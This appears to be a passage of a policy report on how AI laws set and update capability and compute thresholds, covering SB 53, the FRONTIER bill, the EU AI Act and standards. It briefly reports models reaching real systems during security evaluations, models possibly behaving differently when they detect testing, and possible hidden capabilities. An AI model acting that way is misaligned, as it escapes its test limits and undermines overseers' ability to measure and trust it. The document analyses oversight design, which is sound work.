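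Leaving the thresholds to developers is defensible because they know their models best, and a legislature that wrote a hacking test in 2024 would probably have chosen one that every leading model now passes. SB 53 also makes voluntary promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But two companies with equally capable models can have different duties, with the more cautious company bound by heavier ones.

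### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would also have developers set their own thresholds. But it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The finding would have to include the facts and main reasons behind it.

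In an emergency, the Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require the full written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

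Anyone who broke an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was willful. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose the use of its best model for six weeks before a judge looked at the case.

The bill would not require a test for any of this. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, a technical assessment must apply them before the written finding, but the emergency section does not require the Secretary to publish any. An order therefore depends on an official's judgment of risk, and test results are only part of the evidence. This makes the power useful against a danger nobody listed in advance, but a company cannot know beforehand which test result would stop its release.

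The word "imminent" adds to the uncertainty. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk, like SB 53's, requires only a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very costly damage. Read literally, this means a present risk counts as imminent even if the harm is years away. A court might well decide that Congress meant something narrower. Obernolte could settle the question by adding a sentence on how soon the harm must be likely.

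The bill would also require every "very large" developer to retain a licensed outside verifier. If "emergent model capabilities" showed that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk only through emergency orders. It also lists SB 53 and RAISE among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets, so federal verifiers and orders would replace much of what those states require.

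### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model yet at hacking. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

No law required this restriction. SB 53 was in force, and supplying the model to other companies for their own use probably counted as deployment, so Anthropic had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and follow its own framework. A legal duty to restrict access could have come only from Anthropic's own commitments in that framework. The Commission could not yet enforce the EU's rules for GPAI models. RAISE had not taken effect, and the text of the FRONTIER bill dates from July. Even if the bill had been law, the Secretary would have had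 trouble calling the danger imminent once Anthropic had held the model back.

A company that wanted to release such a model to everyone would have been a better test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, though the test network had no active defences. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe and asked whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

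Epoch AI tried to settle this argument in June with *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute arose because people had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

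Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

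Epoch AI's review did not trigger a duty under any of these laws, but it shows how much a trigger's exact wording matters. A trigger that covered a leap in either finding or exploiting flaws would have applied to Mythos Preview, but one that required a leap in both would have left a regulator undecided two months after Anthropic had acted. A threshold of "six months ahead of trend" would have been disputed for a different reason, because the best estimate was above it but the confidence interval reached well below it.

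### OpenAI's Astra models

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

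Irregular, an outside testing company, also found a large improvement, though its results did not clearly match the wording of the Critical threshold. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) followed on 1 December. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, and its fastest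 run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical. Zero Energy fits the second half of OpenAI's definition, which covers new attacks on well-defended targets, better than the first half, which covers many real systems. The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The developer had also switched off their cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

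OpenAI's August conclusion had legal consequences. If its SB 53 framework used the same Critical level, California law required the company, from 6 August, to apply the safeguards it had promised for that level. OpenAI's own conclusion triggered this duty. If the company had not chosen to publish that conclusion, the state might have had to wait up to three months to learn of it from the next confidential summary of internal risks. In the EU, the Commission had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Because OpenAI has signed the code, it had to decide which of its own tiers Astra had reached and report to the Commission's AI Office when it brought the model to the EU market.

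AISI's results triggered no duties under these laws, but their timing shows why a rule has to specify when a duty starts as well as who tests the model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it a few days later, and AISI published its findings about two weeks after that. A duty that began only on publication would have started after the launch, whereas a rule requiring OpenAI to wait for AISI's results would have let the government act before it.

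Suppose the FRONTIER bill had been law and the Secretary had served a provisional order on Astra on 7 August. OpenAI could have asked for a hearing until 17 August, and the Secretary would have had to decide by 16 September at the latest. The provisional order would have lapsed on 21 September. A final order issued on 18 September would have run until 17 December, so AISI's results would have arrived in time for the decision on renewal.

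The Secretary probably could not have justified that first order. "Cannot rule out" means that a company is unsure about an ability, which falls well short of showing a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had also already tightened its controls. But the bill covers internal use and allows orders that apply only where specified safeguards are missing. After the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, the Secretary might reasonably have required OpenAI to test Astra in isolation. An order in December would have needed evidence that the public version's safeguards could fail, and AISI had not tested those safeguards in those runs.

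### Results that arrive after training

By the time a developer gets the results of its final tests, it has already spent the money on training, and a thief can copy the weights. The simplest reply is that most of the harm comes from use, so a trigger that applies before release is often early enough. The developer can also test unfinished versions during training, but those tests can understate what later versions can do. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, and the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

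Testing a model for a dangerous capability can cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A law with a capability trigger therefore needs a few duties that apply before the first test, such as isolating the model and protecting its weights. Planned training compute is the obvious trigger for those duties.

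### Abilities that tests miss

Passing a hacking test shows that a model can hack, at least under the test's conditions, but failing one doesn't show that it can't, because the tester may have used the wrong tools or given up too soon. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran into a related problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) said it could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities without developing more hard tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on other evidence, including a little from Anthropic.

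The model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

A drafter can respond by reversing the burden of proof, so that duties apply unless the developer shows that its model lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI acted on this basis in August, when it could not rule the capability out. This approach is safer, but it works only while testers have tasks that the best models fail. Once the best models pass every task, developers can no longer show that the capability is absent, so every new frontier model triggers the duties and the law in effect goes back to covering models by size.

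### Tests that wear out

The Last Ones was a serious challenge in April. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with a security company, but the first Astra models it tested on Zero Energy beat it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Epoch AI had a similar problem in June, when several benchmarks were too easy to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview.

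A test that every leading model passes can't rank those models, but it can still work as a legal trigger, because a trigger needs only a fixed level of danger. If the legislature is worried about models that can take over a company network, a test for that ability still works when every leading model passes it. The duty would then apply to all of them, which the legislature may not like.

Tests that have become too easy for current models are a problem for higher tiers. A law that requires reporting at one capability level and bans release at the next needs a test hard enough to detect the second, and someone has to build it before models reach that level. A statute that names a particular test will soon be out of date, so it is better for the statute to describe the capability and let someone else choose the current test.

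### Developers who grade themselves

Under the EU code, SB 53 and RAISE, the developer usually decides whether its model has crossed a threshold that the developer set. A company about to launch an expensive product has an obvious incentive to conclude that the model is still below the threshold.

Two outside reviews of Anthropic's August risk report give some idea of how well this works. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out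 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, a mistake in measuring capability matters a great deal. METR's second review, published in November, looked at the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and METR had far more non-public data for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A duty that waited for this outside opinion would have started almost four months after the date METR was judging.

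In the risk report, Anthropic also announced that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that can change a threshold while its models approach it has a weaker duty than one that must ask a regulator first, even though the new thresholds may well be better. SB 53 allows such a change as long as the developer publishes and justifies it.

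Companies that assess their own models don't always understate the danger. OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating months before AISI published results that supported it. A company may also gain from exaggerating, since a model too dangerous for the public sounds impressive to investors. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of something like this in April, though Epoch AI's review mostly cleared the company. A regulator still needs a way to check for both understatement and exaggeration.

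Outside reviewers can improve a company's assessment. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, METR expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. But the company has set the terms of review. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The FRONTIER bill would give licensed verifiers a legal right to see unredacted material at any time. A very large developer would still hire its own verifier, giving the verifier a reason to be agreeable, so the government would have to use its power to revoke licences.

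### Better aim and less warning

Despite these faults, a capability trigger applies duties to the models that have the dangerous capability, including distilled models and reasoning models that a fixed compute threshold can miss. A large but harmless model would escape the heavier duties, and the trigger would not become obsolete as training got cheaper.

The developer, however, loses the months of warning that a compute budget gives. It may not be trying to build the dangerous capability at all. AISI increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, so a company that wants a better coding assistant may end up with a model it cannot release on schedule.

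Forecasts help only a little. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the earlier projections. If a law had set its trigger at a task length eight times the November 2025 level, or three doublings, a company would have expected to reach it in 24 months by the first estimate and in about 14 by the second.

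A drafter can still give developers some warning before these duties start. The regulator can publish each test's conditions and passing level in advance, though not the test itself, since developers could train on it. The EU code's forecasts of when a developer will reach its next tier are also useful, even if they are often wrong, because they make the company think about safeguards early. Lighter consequences can start at a lower level than heavier ones, so a company that has just had to report a result knows that a restriction on release may be next.

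## Giving a regulator power to update the law

A legislature that writes a figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP into a statute has to pass another statute to change it. Most drafters would rather let a regulator change it, but then they have to decide how much the regulator may change, how quickly, and who can block the change. American officials faced the same questions about computers in the 1990s.

### The limit on supercomputer exports

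The United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures speed, while training compute is a total number of operations, but both appeal to officials because an engineer can calculate them from a specification. Ordinary commercial machines soon became faster than the limit. The Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. In 1996 a company needed a licence to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in China or Russia. By 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS.

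Raising the number was legally easy because a regulation set it. In 1997, Congress slowed the process by requiring the president to report each increase for such countries and then wait 180 days. It later cut the wait to 60 days.

Then the measure itself stopped working, because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work without any single machine exceeding the limit. For several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*, and in 2006 the Department of Commerce replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

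An official who could change only the threshold could not have dealt well with clusters. Training compute has a similar weakness as a measure, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers. A drafter who lets a regulator change the threshold should therefore consider letting it change the measure too, although that is harder legally and politically.

### Delegated and implementing acts

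EU law has two procedures for this kind of updating. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a law can let the Commission amend or supplement its "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes over what is essential. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted by a simplified procedure, because writing them involved political choices that belonged to the legislature.

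Article 291 covers implementing acts, which help everyone apply a law in the same way without changing its text. The Commission drafts them, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on them. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it cannot veto them. In 2025, the Commission used an implementing act to set up the scientific panel that advises it on AI models.

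Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models, the contents of the technical documentation that companies keep, and the list of high-risk uses. It has less freedom with the list. It can add a use only if the use falls within eight areas that the legislators chose, such as employment and education, and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use only if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection.

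The Commission cannot change the definition of an AI system. Its 2021 proposal would have allowed that, because the definition relied on an annex of programming techniques that the Commission could have amended by delegated act. Parliament and the Council replaced the annex with a general definition in the Act itself. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission also cannot add a banned practice, so legislators had to add the ban on nudification apps through the Omnibus.

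This division is sensible because a regulator that could change the definition of an AI system could bring thousands of ordinary software companies under the Act, or release them from it, without a vote. A new compute threshold affects a few dozen companies at most. Requiring a vote to change the bans is harder to justify. The bans carry the Act's heaviest fines, which is a good reason for a vote, but the nudification apps had two years to spread in the meantime.

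The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority (usually 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population). Either can block the act, but neither can amend it. If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 15 January 2027, the threshold could normally take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July after an extension. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

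### Has the 10²⁵ figure changed?

Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but it also decides whether that duty has arisen. It can raise or lower the compute threshold, and its power to supplement the benchmarks gives it some room to add other measures if compute becomes less informative.

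The Commission does not appear to have used the power, so the original compute threshold seems to still apply. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure.

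The Commission may have wanted some experience of enforcement first, and it could not enforce these rules until August. But because of the delay, a company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for next spring cannot tell whether its model will still be presumed to belong in the upper tier when training ends. A published timetable for the review would help, even if the Commission then kept the figure unchanged.

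The priorities are also slightly odd, because the same note put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Raising the compute threshold is fairly safe in the EU because the Commission can still designate a model below it that turns out to be dangerous, but the Commission relies on such criteria to do so. It would make sense to check that designation works before relying on it more heavily.

### How an American agency changes a rule

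An American agency that wants to change a figure in a regulation normally has to use notice and comment. After answering the comments and publishing the final rule, it must usually wait 30 to 60 days before the rule applies. *Legal Considerations* estimates that the whole process takes from several months to several years. Economically significant rules also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that weighs costs and benefits and coordinates with other departments. Its review typically adds several months.

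An agency can skip some or all of the public steps for "good cause", when following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Department of Commerce did this in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A regulator who discovered a dangerous capability in a cheap model could try the same route. But courts tend to read the exception narrowly, and the speed of AI progress would be a weak argument from an agency that had known about it for years.

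Congress can speed up the process by shortening the comment period, exempting a rule from White House review or setting a deadline. The FRONTIER bill uses deadlines. Under the text drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the second would govern the licensing of outside verifiers. The third would set criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to bring new duties.

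The rulemaking section requires the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. If the comment period takes 60 days and White House review takes 90, the Under Secretary has 30 days left to hire staff, write three proposals, and read and answer the comments. The Under Secretary would probably miss the deadline, as is common in American rulemaking. Large developers would still have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, possibly before being told what a framework must contain. The sponsors could avoid this by starting the developers' year when the final rules are published.

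The bill also lets private organisations update the tests. An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit a plan that names its benchmarks and methods and explains how they will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. A verifier could adopt a harder hacking test without waiting for a new federal rule, so this is probably the quickest way to update anything under the bill. But it depends on an official noticing that a method is obsolete, and two verifiers might disagree about what has replaced it.

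### Why an explicit power is safer

A court can still strike down a regulation that has gone through all these steps if it decides that Congress never gave the agency the power to make it. Since 2024, this has become more likely when the power is only implied.

Under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave an example of a question the courts would now take over: "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

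*Legal Considerations* says she exaggerated somewhat, and illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had authorised the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term did not settle every case. In 2010 the department specified that the term meant motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything from 1 to 3 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court ruled for the department, finding the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the department would have to show either that Congress had implicitly let it define the term or that its definition was the better reading, and it could easily lose.

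The same could happen with "frontier model". Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered models about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but forgot to say who would convert that into a current figure. An agency sets the 2027 figure at 3 × 10²⁵. A company whose model was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations sues, and the agency has to argue that Congress gave it this power implicitly. Even if it could win, the agency may choose a cautious figure to avoid the lawsuit. Congress could prevent most of this problem with one sentence in the statute naming the agency and the term, since *Loper Bright* does not stop an agency from defining a term that Congress has told it to define.

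Under the *major questions doctrine*, the Supreme Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used part of an old statute for its plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, and the Court used the doctrine to reject that plan in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). An agency that tried to license frontier models under a general law, such as one on defence production, would face the same objection.

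The *nondelegation doctrine* limits what Congress can delegate, even explicitly. Congress may not give away legislative power, but it may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent for a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would be left with "filling up the details", but the Court kept the existing test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

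A drafter can give the agency too little discretion or too much. If Congress lets the agency adjust only the compute figure, the agency probably cannot switch to another measure when compute stops being useful, and the law fails the way the MTOPS controls did. If Congress lets the agency define a frontier model however it likes, an opponent can invoke both doctrines, and voters have some reason to complain. Congress could instead let the agency define "frontier model" to cover models that present a kind of risk stated in the law, using compute or any other measure the agency can justify. That power would probably survive a legal challenge. It would give the agency the discretion it needs, and a court could check the agency's choice against the law's stated aim.

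### Four ways to change the number

| | Who changes the compute figure | Direction | How soon a change can apply | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | Either | Normally 3 to 6 months after adoption | Parliament or Council |
| FRONTIER bill | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | 180 days after the final rule | Courts, or Congress by passing a law |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, on a department's advice | Either | Usually the January after a bill passes | Legislature or governor |
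| South Korea's AI Basic Act | President, by decree | Either | After cabinet discussion and public notice | Courts, or the National Assembly by passing a law |

California chose the weakest form of delegation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how easily a company can tell before training whether the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are good criteria, but the department's recommendations don't change the law. If the department proposes a new threshold in its first report, a legislator has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it by the autumn and the governor has to sign it. The new threshold would then normally apply from January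 2028.

A year is reasonable for legislation, but legislators may not take up the recommendation, because correcting a definition wins few votes and the companies that benefit from the old one will lobby to keep it. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency set the compute threshold itself.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires safety measures for AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but leaves the amount to a presidential decree. The first decree set it at 10²⁶ FLOP. The president can change the figure without a vote in the National Assembly, which makes this potentially the fastest of the four designs to update. It is also the one in which elected legislators decided the least, since a decree could set the figure so high that the safety duties apply to nobody.

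### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, three kinds of threshold: the 10²⁶ compute figure, and the revenue and spending figures that determine which developers count as "large" or "very large". A large developer, for example, has had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision and its basis.

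This is reasonable for the money thresholds, which usually need to rise because inflation makes a fixed dollar amount cover smaller and smaller companies. The compute threshold may need to fall instead, because better training methods let models reach dangerous capabilities with less compute.

Suppose the bill becomes law in early 2027, and at about the same time a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can reliably break into well-defended networks. If the compute needed for that ability halves every 8 months, another developer can match it by the autumn with 10²⁶ operations, which is exactly the bill's threshold. By the first two-yearly review, in early 2029, the compute needed has fallen to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the halving time is 16 months, it falls to the threshold in mid-2028 and to about 7 × 10²⁵ by the review.

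In either case, the Under Secretary could conclude that developers were building dangerous models well below the threshold but would have no power to lower it. According to the text for the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill's thresholds should cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. An official who applied that standard in 2029 might find that it called for a lower threshold. She could not lower it by reinterpreting "frontier model" either, because a court would see that the statute sets a number and explicitly allows her to change it only upward.

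A model below the threshold is not a frontier model under the bill, so the emergency orders would also not apply to it, however dangerous it was. States might not be able to regulate such a model either. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a ban on new state obligations for AI developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency", audits and incident reporting, and names laws in Illinois (SB 315), California and New York as targets. A state's power to regulate a dangerous model below the federal threshold would depend on how a court read the word "frontier". If the court decided that the ban covered such models, Congress would have to amend the law.

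Raising the figure too far would also be hard to undo. If an Under Secretary raised it to 10²⁷ and a successor thought that was too high, the successor could try to repeal the regulation and argue that this merely restored the original number. The bill does not specify whether that is allowed.

One argument for the restriction is that a small laboratory training models at 10²⁵ operations would know that no official could bring it under the law. It could plan accordingly, and investors would like that certainty. An office with limited staff will also probably want to raise the threshold as more models cross it. Some legislators may support a federal law only if its scope can't expand without their consent.

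An increase could not take effect until 180 days after publication in final form. This wait would mostly keep companies under duties that the Under Secretary had already found unnecessary. It would be much more useful for a decrease, which the bill does not permit, because companies need that kind of notice before they take on new duties.

Two modest changes would fix most of this. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute figure within a stated range, with the 180 days' notice, and it could add a power to designate individual models below that figure, as the EU has done. If that is too much for the sponsors, they could at least require the review held every two years to consider lowering the figure, so that the Under Secretary would have to tell Congress when it was too high.

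A smaller error needs fixing in any case. The print of 22 July gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The sponsors clearly meant 10²⁶, the figure in their summary. An upward-only power could correct this particular mistake.

### Where the FRONTIER bill stands

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors included Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bipartisan support gives it a better start than most AI bills have had.

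A bill normally needs a *markup* next, a meeting where a committee debates and amends the text before deciding whether to send it to the full House. In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a markup in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. No markup seems to have taken place by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which is very unlikely. Its sponsors could correct the threshold power when they reintroduce it.

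### The democratic objection

Opponents of delegation argue that it takes decisions away from people whom voters can remove. The FRONTIER bill gives this argument some support. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill's definition of the office doesn't mention a Senate vote. The Under Secretary could release a company from its duties by raising a threshold. Congress can overturn a new regulation by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution and would often have little reason to side with Congress against the administration's own officials. The European arrangement provides a stronger check, because either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act without the other's agreement.

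Delegation can also make lobbying less visible, as Bitkom's objection to the Council's 2022 text implied. The upward-only design would give the companies a further advantage, because they could ask for relief but nobody could ask for wider coverage.

The way legislators choose these numbers somewhat weakens the objection. A regulator working in public can be more accountable for a technical figure than elected negotiators working in private. The EU's negotiators cut their threshold tenfold in eight days, in private, and gave no public reason. An American agency that did the same would probably lose in court, because notice-and-comment rules require it to explain its choice.

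Leaving the number fixed also changes policy without a vote and without anyone having to defend the change. If training methods improve as fast as in the example above, then within two years a law meant to cover a certain dangerous ability will no longer cover many of the models that have it.

The objection is much stronger against delegating the purpose of the law. It is a political choice whether a statute should prevent mass casualties, protect workers from biased software or keep small companies competitive, and a regulator who can redefine "frontier model" without guidance is in effect making that choice. So the legislature should state the harm in the statute and let the regulator raise or lower the figure, with published reasons. Switching to a different measure is a bigger step, and it would be sensible to let the legislature veto it. In the US, blocking the switch would take another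 statute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto an agency's decision without sending a bill to the president. An American drafter would therefore do better to authorise alternative measures from the start.

As a workable compromise, Congress could set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let the regulator move it anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. The regulator could then lower the threshold as the compute needed for a given ability falls. At the rates of progress in the example above, it could do this for roughly two to four and a half years before having to go back to Congress.

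## Leaving technical detail to standards and codes of practice

A regulator can update a compute threshold by changing one figure, but most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are set out in words such as "appropriate". The EU relies on private standards bodies to turn those words into requirements a company can test its systems against. For general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, it used a code of practice instead, which was quicker.

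### What "appropriate" accuracy means

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject". Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are well qualified. If the software rejects everybody, it is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate but useless. A better version selects 80 qualified applicants and 80 unqualified ones. It is right about 80 + 820 = 900 people, so it is also 90% accurate. Suppose half the qualified applicants are women, and this version selects 45 of the qualified men and 35 of the qualified women. It misses 10% of the qualified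 men and 30% of the qualified women, but its overall accuracy is still 90%.

Robustness raises similar questions. An applicant who submits the same CV in a different layout should presumably get the same result, but somebody has to decide which changes to test and how often the result may change.

Legislators had good reason to leave the technical detail open, since a test that suits recruitment software would make no sense for a device that reads X-rays. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. The legislature sets "essential requirements" and standards bodies supply the detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

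### From the statute to the Official Journal

The Commission starts the process with a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the adopted text.

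Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts. Seven Commission officials observe the work without a vote. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public consultation, and the national bodies decide whether to approve it. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard has been cited, following it creates a presumption of conformity. If a cited accuracy standard existed and the recruitment company followed it, an authority would have to presume that the software met the Act's accuracy requirement, unless the authority could show otherwise. Companies may prove compliance without following a standard, but then they have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

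Certain EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. For products with high-risk AI, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows this only if the standards, or an official substitute, cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A single missing standard could therefore force a manufacturer to pay an outside assessor.

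If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can instead write its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, and adopt them as an implementing act. These carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard.

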